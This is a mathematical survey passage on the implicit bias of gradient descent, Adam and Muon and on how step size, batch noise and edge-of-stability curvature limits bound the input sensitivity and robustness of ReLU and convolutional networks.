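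For networks with more than two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues proved only that the limit is a stationary point, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. In the two-pixel image, the starting weights can determine which stationary point the network reaches. If a four-layer network has the same positive starting weights in every layer and takes very small steps, each layer's brightness weight grows in proportion to four times its own cube, and its contrast weight in proportion to three times its own cube. Growth is then fast enough for a larger starting weight to outweigh a smaller multiplier. If the two weights start equal, the network ends up using brightness alone, and the boundary is at distance 4. If the contrast weight starts more than 16% larger, the network ends up using contrast alone, with $\hat\beta=(0,\tfrac13)$ and the boundary at distance 3. In a two-layer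 network, each weight grows in proportion to itself, so brightness always dominates eventually.

### Filters smaller than the image

Practical CNNs use small filters, which Gunasekar and colleagues note can change the result. In *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021) calculated the smallest sum of squared weights for two-layer linear networks whose filters cover $K$ of the $D$ pixels. The networks could have several filters, each with its own output channel. For greyscale images, they proved that the number of filters doesn't affect this minimum, whatever the filter size.

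The smallest sum does depend on the size of the filters. With $K=D$, it is $2\|\hat\beta\|_1$, as before. With $K=1$, it is $2\sqrt D\,\|\beta\|_2$, because a one-pixel filter multiplies every frequency by the same number and so favours none. In the two-pixel example, shrinking the filter from two pixels to one would move the boundary from distance 4 back to distance 5. Even with $K=2$, the formula involves an optimisation that probably has no simple solution, although it gives neighbouring frequencies similar weights.

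A bound for intermediate filter sizes is easier to find. A filter of $K$ pixels multiplies each frequency by at most $\sqrt{K/D}$ times the filter's length. The smallest sum of squared weights that can represent a classifier $\beta$ therefore lies between $2\sqrt{D/K}\,\|\beta\|_2$ and $2\sqrt D\,\|\beta\|_2$. The classifier that minimises this sum is at most $\sqrt K$ times as long as the shortest one that fits the data. With a 3×3 filter, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example is at least a third of the best possible, however large the image. Small filters bring the norm that gradient descent favours much closer to the norm that must be small for predictions to be stable, at least in linear networks and if gradient descent finds the true minimum.

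With colour images, the norm can depend on the number of filters. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that it no longer does once there are at least $K$ filters per input channel, and they conjecture that one per input channel is enough. They tested the conjecture on networks trained by gradient descent. Extra filters did not change the measured norm in linear CNNs on CIFAR-10 or MNIST's handwritten digits, or in ReLU networks on MNIST.

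### ReLU networks and the normalised margin

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a result that covers deep ReLU networks. They assume that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. A ReLU CNN with $L$ layers is homogeneous if it has no bias terms (constants added before each activation). They also assume an exponential, logistic or similar loss that at some point falls low enough for every training image to be classified correctly.

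Write $\theta$ for the vector of all the weights and $q_{\min}$ for the smallest margin on the training set. The normalised margin in their theorem is

$$\bar\gamma=\frac{q_{\min}}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

Lyu and Li proved that, once the network fits the data, the weights grow without limit and a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases. For the exponential loss $\mathcal L=\sum_n e^{-q_n}$, this version is $\tilde\gamma=\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|_2^L$. Since $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ differs from $q_{\min}$ by at most the logarithm of the number of images, the difference between $\tilde\gamma$ and $\bar\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

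The argument for gradient flow is short. Let $v=\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle$, which measures how strongly the gradient pushes the weights outward. Homogeneity gives $v=L\sum_n q_ne^{-q_n}$. Every $q_n$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, so $v\ge L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$. Differentiating $\log\tilde\gamma$ and using this inequality gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-\frac{L\,v}{\|\theta\|^2}\;\ge\;\frac Lv\left(\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2-\frac{v^2}{\|\theta\|^2}\right)\ge0.$$

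The bracket is the squared length of the gradient's component perpendicular to $\theta$. The smoothed margin therefore rises whenever the gradient changes the direction of the weights as well as increasing their norm.

Each direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for minimising $\|\theta\|_2$ with every margin at least 1. Lyu and Li found a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction converges under gradient flow for a broad class of homogeneous networks, including ordinary ReLU networks.

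How does this norm relate to stability? By the inequality between sums and products in the previous section, a network whose filters cover at most $k$ positions has a product of spectral norms no larger than $(k\|\theta\|_2^2/L)^{L/2}$. Dividing the margin by this bound shows that no perturbation shorter than

$$\bar\gamma\left(\frac Lk\right)^{L/2}$$

can alter the label of a training image. A rise in the normalised margin raises this safe distance in the same proportion.

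The bound can be very loose. For example, if a network has ten layers that each pass on 100 numbers unchanged, the product of their spectral norms is 1. Their squared weights add up to 1,000, so the inequality only shows that the product is at most $10^{10}$. The gap is this large because the sum of squares counts all 100 directions in each layer, while the spectral norm depends only on the direction that the layer stretches most.

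Ji and Telgarsky proved that when gradient flow trains a fully connected linear network with one output, each layer comes to respond only to the single direction that the layer below produces. All layers also end up with equal shares of the squared weights. As a result, the ratios between the Lipschitz constant, the product of spectral norms and the bound from the sum of squares approach 1 as training continues. The proof relies on the layers being linear, so it does not rule out a gap between these quantities in ReLU networks.

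*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that the limit need not have the largest possible normalised margin either. For example, when the four-layer network above uses contrast alone, its normalised margin is about 0.19 in the limit, whereas using brightness alone would give 0.25. Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees that the margin won't end below the smoothed value it had when the network first fitted the data, but it doesn't limit how low that value can be.

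Convergence is also slow. For a network of $L$ layers, $\|\theta\|_2^L$ grows only as the logarithm of the training time. Lyu and Li trained CNNs on MNIST using SGD with a constant step size, and after 10,000 passes through the data the normalised margin had reached only about $1.8\times10^{-4}$. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$. Longer training also noticeably increased the distance to the decision boundary on both training and test images. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers gradient flow for ReLU networks but requires smoother activations for gradient descent with finite steps.

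### Very wide networks

In a sufficiently wide network, the weights barely have to move to fit the training data. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, describe this regime, known as lazy training, with a linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\langle g(x),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at the start of training. It is a fixed representation of the image, and training changes only the displacement $\theta-\theta_0$. As the width tends to infinity, the inner product of two such gradients tends to a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which has its own RKHS and norm.

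Under squared error, gradient descent then finds the interpolating function (one that fits every training example exactly) with the smallest NTK norm. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training images' representations to the displacement, so the displacement is always such a sum. Only one displacement of that form fits the data. Any other displacement that fits is longer, because it equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training representations.

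This argument shows that gradient descent reaches the solution closest to its starting point, so the result depends on where training begins. Consider a linear model with two weights, one training input $(4,3)$ and a target score of 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at $(0.16,0.12)$, with norm 0.2. Starting from $(0,1)$, it ends at $(-0.32,0.76)$, with norm 0.82. Both solutions fit the data exactly, but the second is four times as sensitive to noise. For the NTK, the learned function has the smallest norm only if the network's initial output is zero for every image. Otherwise the theorem applies only to the change that training adds to the initial function. A linear classifier trained with the logistic loss doesn't have this problem, because its weights keep growing until the starting values are negligible in comparison.

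The favoured norm in this setting is at last an RKHS norm, but it belongs to a different kernel from the one in Bietti and Mairal's 2017 stability theorem. The earlier representation never moves two images further apart. In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, they prove that the NTK representation of a two-layer ReLU network satisfies only

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|\le\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x'\|)\,\|x-x'\|}+2\|x-x'\|.$$

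For images of length 1 that are 0.01 apart, this bound allows the representations to be up to 0.12 apart, and the actual distance is about 0.08. As the images get closer, the ratio of the distance between their representations to the distance between the images grows without limit.

The cause is the corner of the ReLU, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to a first-layer weight contains this slope. For two images separated by an angle $\alpha$, a fraction $\alpha/\pi$ of randomly initialised neurons are active for one image and inactive for the other. The squared distance between the representations is therefore roughly proportional to $\alpha$, and the distance to $\sqrt\alpha$.

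*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) disputes this finding, arguing that $K(\cdot,x')$, with the second image held fixed, is Lipschitz near $x'$. When the angle $\alpha$ is small, $K(x,x')$ changes in proportion to $\alpha$, as that paper argues, but the distance between representations depends on the square root of that change. Bietti and Mairal's proposition is about the distance, so the two claims are compatible.

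A small NTK norm therefore gives weaker protection than a small norm in the earlier RKHS. Suppose two images of length 1 are 0.01 apart and have target scores of $+1$ and $-1$. Any function that fits both must have a slope of at least 200 somewhere between them. In the earlier RKHS its norm must also be at least 200, but an NTK norm of about 25 is enough. More generally, Bietti and Mairal conclude that the RKHS of the NTK contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

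The representation is still stable to deformations, with a worse bound. For a convolutional NTK with $n$ layers, they prove that

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|\le\Big(c_1n^{7/4}\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty^{1/2}+c_2n^2\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty+\frac{c_3\sqrt{n+1}}{\sigma_n}\|\tau\|_\infty\Big)\|x\|,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ increase with the patch size. If the stretching falls from 1% to 0.01%, the first term falls by a factor of 10, whereas the corresponding term in the 2017 theorem would fall by a factor of 100. The dependence on depth is also worse, partly because the NTK representation itself gets longer as layers are added. In a test on deformed handwritten digits with two convolutional layers, the distance from the original digit grew faster for the NTK than for the kernel that results from training only the last layer. The growth for small deformations was close to a square root, as the theory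 predicts.

Bietti and Mairal present this as a trade-off. The NTK's space contains functions that are less smooth, so training all the layers lets the network approximate more targets but reduces its stability. Stability also depends on the activation. For two-layer networks with the softplus activation, a smooth version of the ReLU, they prove that the NTK representation stretches distances between images of length 1 by a factor of at most about 1.75.

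They also point out that a network of finite width doesn't belong to the NTK's RKHS, and may therefore be less stable than the infinitely wide limit, at least away from the training data. They suggest this gap could be a source of adversarial examples. It is also unclear how far lazy training describes real networks. They mention some evidence for it early in training and in the outermost layers, but lazy training cannot explain how the first layers learn useful filters.

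Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied squared error without assuming a wide network. Their models have one or two ReLU neurons, and their data are random vectors with so many dimensions that any two are nearly perpendicular. They proved that gradient descent ends close to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, but not exactly at it. With $n$ examples in $d$ equally variable dimensions, the gap is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. The minimum-norm result is exact when the data are exactly perpendicular, but no such rule exists for worst-case data, even with one neuron. For a single ReLU neuron the ℓ2 norm equals the Lipschitz constant, so here too gradient descent nearly minimises the norm that matters for stability. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy the condition on the data, because their pixel values are never negative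 and two photographs are usually far from perpendicular.

### Adam and Muon

All the results so far concern gradient descent, but many networks are trained with other optimisers. Adam, the most common alternative, gives each weight its own step size. It divides a running average of the weight's recent gradients, known as momentum, by the square root of a running average of their squares. When the gradients are steady, every weight moves by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

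Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix $W$. It computes a momentum matrix $M$ from recent gradients and factors it as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, the singular value decomposition. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the factors by which $M$ stretches along them. Muon sets all these factors to 1 and updates the weights by

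$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $M$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.1, gradient descent with momentum and $\eta=0.1$ changes the two corresponding weights by 0.3 and 0.01, while Muon changes both by 0.1. In practice Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with repeated matrix multiplications.

Each of these methods is, at least approximately, steepest descent, meaning that it takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. The methods differ in how they measure size. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm. Adam roughly follows the sign of each weight's gradient, which is the steepest step when size is the largest change to any single weight (the ℓ∞ norm). Muon uses the largest spectral norm of any layer's change.

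Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam and Muon favour different norms. Adam's limit satisfies the KKT conditions of Lyu and Li's problem with the ℓ2 norm replaced by the size of the largest weight. For Muon, the replacement is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorem assumes that the activations are smooth, that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and that the weights settle in a direction with a positive margin. It covers training without weight decay, because weight decay would change the problem by limiting the size of the weights.

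Their experiments agree with the theorem. They trained networks with one hidden layer to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalised gradient descent achieved the largest margin relative to the ℓ2 norm, and Muon the largest relative to the spectral norm. Adam and Signum, which uses only the sign of the momentum, achieved the largest margins relative to the biggest weight. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, which are not smooth enough for the theorem to cover.

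The effect on robustness is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. The two-pixel image with Fourier coefficients $(4,3)$ has pixel values of 4.95 and 0.71. Descent that uses only the signs of the gradient ends with equal weights on the two pixels, which puts the boundary at a Euclidean distance of 4 from the image, compared with 5 for gradient descent. But Faghri and colleagues' results show that this classifier tolerates the largest possible change when size is measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. Its limit is 5.7, compared with 5.1 for gradient descent.

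In deep networks, Adam's favoured norm constrains the spectral norms only weakly. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and no weight larger than 0.01, can have a spectral norm of up to 5.1. Muon's favoured norm, the largest spectral norm of any layer, is much closer to the product of spectral norms in the stability bound for ReLU networks. We can rescale the layers of such a network to have equal spectral norms without changing its predictions, and the product then equals the largest spectral norm raised to the power $L$. A network with the largest possible margin relative to Muon's norm therefore also has the largest possible ratio of margin to product.

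Two gaps remain between this observation and a stability theorem for CNNs trained with Muon. First, Gronich and Vardi's theorem requires smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, which can increase distances, whereas the stability bound requires activations that never do. Linear networks satisfy both conditions, but ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth. Second, a convolutional layer reuses its filters across overlapping patches, so its spectral norm can be up to $\sqrt k$ times that of the matrix of filter weights. Gronich and Vardi measured margins rather than resistance to perturbations, and they list the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

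The norm that Adam is predicted to favour depends on whether the analysis includes the tiny constant normally added to the denominator of each step to avoid division by zero. Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the constant and found that Adam favours the ℓ2 norm, as gradient descent does. As the gradients shrink towards zero, the constant eventually dominates the denominator, so Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because in practice training usually stops long before it matters.

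## Theorems on step size and mini-batch noise

Gradient flow can end at any minimum of the loss, however narrow. Real training takes finite steps, and a step too long for a narrow minimum overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side. The step size therefore restricts where training can end, whatever the starting weights. Several theorems show that this restriction limits how fast the prediction changes with the image.

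### The curvature limit

For a loss with a single weight, $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, the gradient is $\lambda w$, so a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The weight moves away from the minimum if this factor is below $-1$, which happens when $\lambda>2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies $w$ by $-0.9$, so $w$ converges to the minimum while changing sign at every step. At 21, the factor is $-1.1$, and $w$ moves further from the minimum with every step.

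With many weights, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. The largest curvature in any direction is $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry prove in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (2021) that SGD can settle at a minimum only if $\lambda_{\max}\le2/\eta$. This holds for every batch size because the average SGD step equals the full-batch step. Papers call such a minimum stable, but they are referring to the weights during training, not to the predictions.

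Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent the largest eigenvalue typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value. They named this regime the edge of stability.

Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ and the network fits all $n$ training images exactly. The Hessian is then

$$\nabla^2L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_ia_i^\top,\qquad a_i=\nabla_Wf(x_i).$$

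Curvature at a perfect fit thus measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights.

### Why small batches tighten the limit

A full-batch step uses the average curvature over all images, while a step on one image uses only that image's curvature. Suppose a network has one weight and two training images, which contribute curvatures of 38 and 0. The average is 19, so full-batch gradient descent with $\eta=0.1$ converges. SGD with a batch size of 1 multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by $-2.8$ or by 1, with equal probability. The expected squared distance therefore grows by a factor of 4.4 per step, and the weight moves away from the minimum. If both images had a curvature of 19, the two methods would take identical steps.

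Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that SGD with a batch size of 1 can settle at a perfect fit only if the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) is at most $2/\eta$. By the formula above, the trace is the mean of $\|a_i\|^2$ over the training images.

A single step is enough to see why. Displace the weights from the minimum by a random vector $\delta$ with variance 1 in every direction. A step on image $i$ changes $\delta$ to $\delta-\eta\,a_i\langle a_i,\delta\rangle$, so the expected squared length of $\delta$ changes by

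$$-2\eta\;\text{mean}\|a_i\|^2+\eta^2\;\text{mean}\|a_i\|^4.$$

If this is positive, the displacement grows, so SGD can settle only if the mean of $\|a_i\|^4$ is at most $2/\eta$ times the mean of $\|a_i\|^2$. The mean of $\|a_i\|^4$ is at least the square of the mean of $\|a_i\|^2$, so settling also requires the mean of $\|a_i\|^2$ to be at most $2/\eta$.

Wu and Su's trace condition applies near a minimum that SGD reaches. With large steps, practical networks often stay at a low loss for a long time without converging. In that case, Wu and Su bound only the Hessian's Frobenius norm, which is never larger than the trace and can be much smaller.

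### From weights to pixels

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, link curvature to the image through the first layer, which multiplies the pixels by a weight matrix $W_1$. The output depends on $W_1$ and $x$ only through the product $h=W_1x$. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $h$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_1}f=g\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_xf=W_1^\top g.$$

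The first gradient has length $\|g\|\|x\|$, and the second has length at most $\|W_1\|\|g\|$. Therefore

$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|.$$

If a network's output is sensitive to changes in the input pixels, it must also be sensitive to changes in the first-layer weights, unless $\|W_1\|$ is large or the image's pixel values are small.

Suppose $\eta=0.1$, $n=50{,}000$, $\|x\|=10$ for every image, and $\|W_1\|=2$. Full-batch gradient descent requires $\lambda_{\max}\le20$. In the direction of $a_i$, image $i$ alone contributes a curvature of $\|a_i\|^2/n$, so $\|a_i\|^2$ is at most a million and $\|a_i\|$ at most 1,000. The input gradient is at most a fifth of that, or 200. If the gradient were that large, a perturbation of length 0.0025 would eliminate a margin of ½.

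With a batch size of 1, the mean of $\|a_i\|^2$ is at most 20. The root-mean-square (RMS) input gradient is then at most 0.9, and no more than 1% of the training images can have a gradient above 9. The inequality for fourth powers also limits the gradient at every image to about 13.

| Batch size | Quantity that cannot exceed 20 | Limit on the RMS input gradient | Limit at any one training image |
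|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Largest eigenvalue | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | Sum of the eigenvalues | 0.9 | 13 |

The full-batch limit is so loose because the vectors $a_i$ may be perpendicular to each other. Each image then has its own direction in weight space, and averaging over 50,000 images reduces the curvature in that direction.

Ma and Ying's original limit on the trace was much weaker than Wu and Su's because it grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a million weights, it would allow an RMS input gradient of about 890. Ma and Ying also ran experiments, training a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and the CNN VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with various step sizes and batch sizes. The average gradients with respect to the weights and to the pixels were strongly correlated across runs, which supports the link between them. Both tended to be smaller with large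 steps and small batches.

The inequality does not limit $\|W_1\|$, because rescaling the layers can make it as large as we like, as in the four-pixel network. Ma and Ying argue that SGD avoids such unbalanced solutions, because training with very small steps keeps the difference between the sizes of neighbouring layers almost constant. In their fully connected network, the average norm of $W_1$ rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had almost stopped growing by the end. Although this is reassuring for that network, it does not limit $\|W_1\|$ in others.

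The calculation also covers only the training images. Ma and Ying extend it to nearby images by noting that a small change to $x$ has the same effect on $W_1x$ as a suitable small change to $W_1$. If the gradient with respect to the weights grows by at most a fixed factor when the weights move by a distance $\rho$, the bound on the input gradient holds, up to a similar factor, within $\rho\|x\|/\|W_1\|$ of a training image. With $\rho=0.1$ and the numbers above, that radius is 0.5. They assume this smoothness and do not derive it for any particular network.

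All these numbers are for squared error. The logistic loss flattens as the margins grow, so the curvature limit eventually stops restricting the network. At a margin of 10, the second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is about 22,000 times smaller than that of squared error.

### What weight sharing changes

Ma and Ying point out that CNNs also have a first layer of the form $W_1x$. But the entries of $W_1$ in a CNN are copies of a few filter weights, and training can change only the filter. If $p_j(x)$ is the patch at position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the filter's response there, the gradient for the filter $w$ is

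$$\nabla_wf=\sum_jg_j\,p_j(x).$$

The terms of this sum can reinforce each other. If the terms at $J$ positions are equal, the gradient is $\sqrt J$ times as long as it would be with a separate filter at each position, so the curvature limit becomes stricter.

They can also cancel, for example if the last layer's weights in the four-pixel network are changed to ½ at position 1, $-½$ at position 3 and zero elsewhere. The striped image $(1,0,1,0)$ has the same patch at both positions, so $\nabla_wf=0$. The input gradient at $a=10$ still has length 7.1, which violates the inequality. If the striped image is the only training image, the last layer's weights contribute a curvature of 2 for any positive $a$, so a curvature limit of 20 doesn't restrict $a$.

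The limits in the table are therefore proven only for a first layer without weight sharing. If the last layer gives every position the same weight, as in the original four-pixel network, the active patches cannot cancel completely, because each has a positive inner product with the filter. Ma and Ying's extension to nearby images also fails for CNNs, because changing a filter affects the whole image and cannot reproduce a change in one corner.

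### Implicit gradient regularisation

The step size also affects the path that training takes before it settles. Barrett and Dherin (2020) and Smith and colleagues (2020) describe this effect, known as implicit gradient regularisation, as a change to the loss. A gradient descent step follows a straight line, while gradient flow curves as the slope changes. Up to terms of order $\eta^3$, the step ends where gradient flow would end on the modified loss

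$$\tilde L=L+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

Expanding the flow on $\tilde L$ over a time $\eta$ confirms this. The weights move by $-\eta\nabla\tilde L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$. The extra term in the modified loss contributes $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$ to $-\eta\nabla\tilde L$. This cancels the second term and leaves the ordinary step, $-\eta\nabla L$.

For SGD that visits the batches in random order, the average path over one pass through the data follows a similar modified loss. The penalty is then $\frac\eta4$ times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. With a batch size of 1, the gradient for image $i$ is $(f(x_i)-y_i)\,a_i$. Without weight sharing, Ma and Ying's inequality shows that the penalty is at least

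$$\frac\eta4\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(f(x_i)-y_i)^2\,\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{\|W_1\|^2}\,\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2.$$

This is an average of squared input gradients, weighted mainly by the squared training errors. With $\eta=0.01$, $\|x\|=10$ and $\|W_1\|=2$, each squared gradient has a coefficient of 0.0625 when the error is 1, and 0.000625 when the error is 0.1. The penalty is zero at a perfect fit, so it is the same for the four-pixel networks with $a=1$ and $a=10$, but it can still influence which of them training approaches. Wu and Su object that the approximation holds only for a finite time, so it cannot explain which minima SGD favours in the long run.

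### How sharply the function can bend

For networks with one hidden layer, the curvature limit yields a bound on the function itself, however its weights are scaled. Mulayoff and colleagues proved it for networks with a single input variable. If SGD with step size $\eta$ can settle at a function $f$ that fits the data exactly, then

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12,$$

provided that no kink of $f$ falls exactly on a training point. A ReLU network of one variable is a chain of straight segments, so the integral adds up the changes of slope at the kinks, each multiplied by $g$ at that point. The function $g$ depends only on the training inputs $X$. It is the smaller of two similar expressions, one for the inputs on each side of $x$. For the right-hand side the expression is

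$$P(X>x)^2\;\mathbb E[X-x\mid X>x]\;\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X>x]^2}.$$

The proof shows that every set of weights that represents $f$ has $\lambda_{\max}\ge1+2\int|f''|\,g$. The 1 comes from the output bias, which shifts all predictions equally. Combining this bound with $\lambda_{\max}\le2/\eta$ gives the theorem.

Suppose many training inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and $\eta=0.1$, so the right-hand side is 9.5. At the centre, $g$ is 0.14, so the slope can change by at most 68. At $x=0.9$, $g$ is 0.00017, so the slope can change by up to about 55,000. Beyond the last training point, $g$ is zero, so the theorem gives no limit on the change in slope.

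Larger steps lower the bound, and Mulayoff and colleagues saw the effect in a single run. When they tripled the step size near a minimum, the loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function.

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the result to inputs with many variables. A hidden neuron with incoming weights $w_k$ and outgoing weight $v_k$ bends the function along a hyperplane, the boundary of the region where the neuron is active. The bound becomes

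$$\sum_k|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k\le\frac1\eta-\frac12,$$

where $g_k$ depends on how the training images lie on either side of that hyperplane. Without the factors $g_k$, the sum is the path norm, which is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant. The bound therefore limits the Lipschitz constant if no $g_k$ is tiny.

Wu and Su study a case in which the limit applies to every neuron. Their two-layer networks have no bias terms, and the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. Every neuron's boundary passes through the centre, so each neuron is active for about half the inputs. The squared gradients for neuron $k$ then average $\frac12\|w_k\|^2+\frac d2v_k^2$, which is at least $\sqrt d\,|v_k|\|w_k\|$. With a batch size of 1, the path norm is therefore at most about $2/(\eta\sqrt d)$, given enough training data. For $\eta=0.1$ and $d=100$, the Lipschitz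 constant is at most about 2 everywhere, including far from the training points, so the step size does keep the predictions stable in this setting.

Results for shallow networks may not hold for deeper ones. Nacson and colleagues found a function that training can settle at when the network has two hidden layers. For any fixed step size, however small, no network with one hidden layer can closely approximate that function while satisfying the curvature limit.

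### Neural shattering

A neuron with a bias term can be active for very few images, and it then contributes little to the average curvature even if its weights are large. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, call this neural shattering, because the neurons' boundaries cut the training set into small pieces. They studied inputs spread uniformly through a ball. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the ball's volume lies in the outer 5% of its radius, where a neuron's boundary can easily separate a few points from the rest.

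Liang and colleagues proved that for two-layer networks that satisfy the curvature limit, the worst-case gap between training and test error shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. For solutions that minimise an objective with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, the known rate is about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension $d$. Halving the gap takes 16 times as much data at the weight-decay rate, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at the curvature-limit rate if $d=99$.

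Shattering also occurred in training. Liang and colleagues fitted 512 noisy samples of a linear function in 10 dimensions with a network of 2,048 neurons. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.9 stayed near the curvature limit and left each neuron active on at most 10% of the data. The network's mean squared error against the true function was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so it had fitted the noise. With a small step size and weight decay, the error was about 0.06.

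On a sphere the problem is even worse. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove that if the training inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere, a two-layer ReLU network can fit any labels of size up to $D$ with

$$\lambda_{\max}\le1+\frac{D^2+2}{n}.$$

For $D=1$ and $n=50{,}000$ this is 1.00006, so gradient descent could stay at such a network with almost any step size below 2.

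A network of this kind can be very sensitive to its input. Suppose each image has a neuron whose boundary separates it from all the others, and two images with labels 1 and 0 are 0.1 apart. Their inner product is 0.995, so the neuron for the image labeled 1 has to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of at most 0.005, which requires a slope of at least 200. Fitting the two labels alone would require a slope of only 10. If the outgoing weight is 1, the incoming weights have length 200, and the large input gradient comes entirely from the factor $\|W_1\|$ in Ma and Ying's inequality.

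A smaller batch would not rule out this network. Each image has $\|a_i\|^2\le4$, so even a step on a single image with $\eta=0.1$ never increases the distance from the minimum in the linear approximation. But this result depends on how the slope is divided between the two layers. If both weights have length 14, $\|a_i\|^2$ is about 400. If most images were fitted this way, SGD with a batch size of 1 could not settle at the minimum, but full-batch gradient descent still could. Small batches therefore help most when training keeps the layers balanced.

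The theorem shows that such networks exist, and experiments suggest that gradient descent finds similar ones. In 50 dimensions, Liang and colleagues trained one network on points from a sphere and another on points from 20 lines. The network trained on the sphere fitted the noise, and most of its neurons were active for less than 10% of the data. Many neurons in the other network were active for 10–40% of the data, and its error against the true function was only 0.07. A network also took far longer to fit noise on MNIST digits than on random Gaussian inputs, so the geometry of real images gives some protection against fitting noise.

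### Filters and patches

A convolutional filter responds to small patches, which are harder to isolate than whole images. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, analysed two-layer ReLU CNNs that average each filter's response over all $J$ positions. They proved that if training satisfies the curvature limit,

$$\sum_k|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k\le\frac1\eta-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2L},$$

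where $R$ is a limit on the length of the images. The last term vanishes at a perfect fit. The factor $g_k$ now depends on all the patches in the training set, and it is small for a filter that responds to only a small share of them.

When the images lie uniformly on a sphere and the patches are small compared with the image, the gap between a convolutional network's training and test error shrinks at a rate close to $n^{-1/6}$. This is because a small patch is usually close to zero in every coordinate, so the patches cluster around the origin and a filter cannot easily pick one out. The curvature limit gives fully connected networks no useful guarantee on the same data.

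The advantage depends on the patches. Suppose no patch is longer than 1 and every image with a nonzero label contains a patch of length 1 that appears nowhere else in the training set. Liang and colleagues proved that a CNN with a separate filter for each such image can then fit all the labels with a largest eigenvalue barely above 1.

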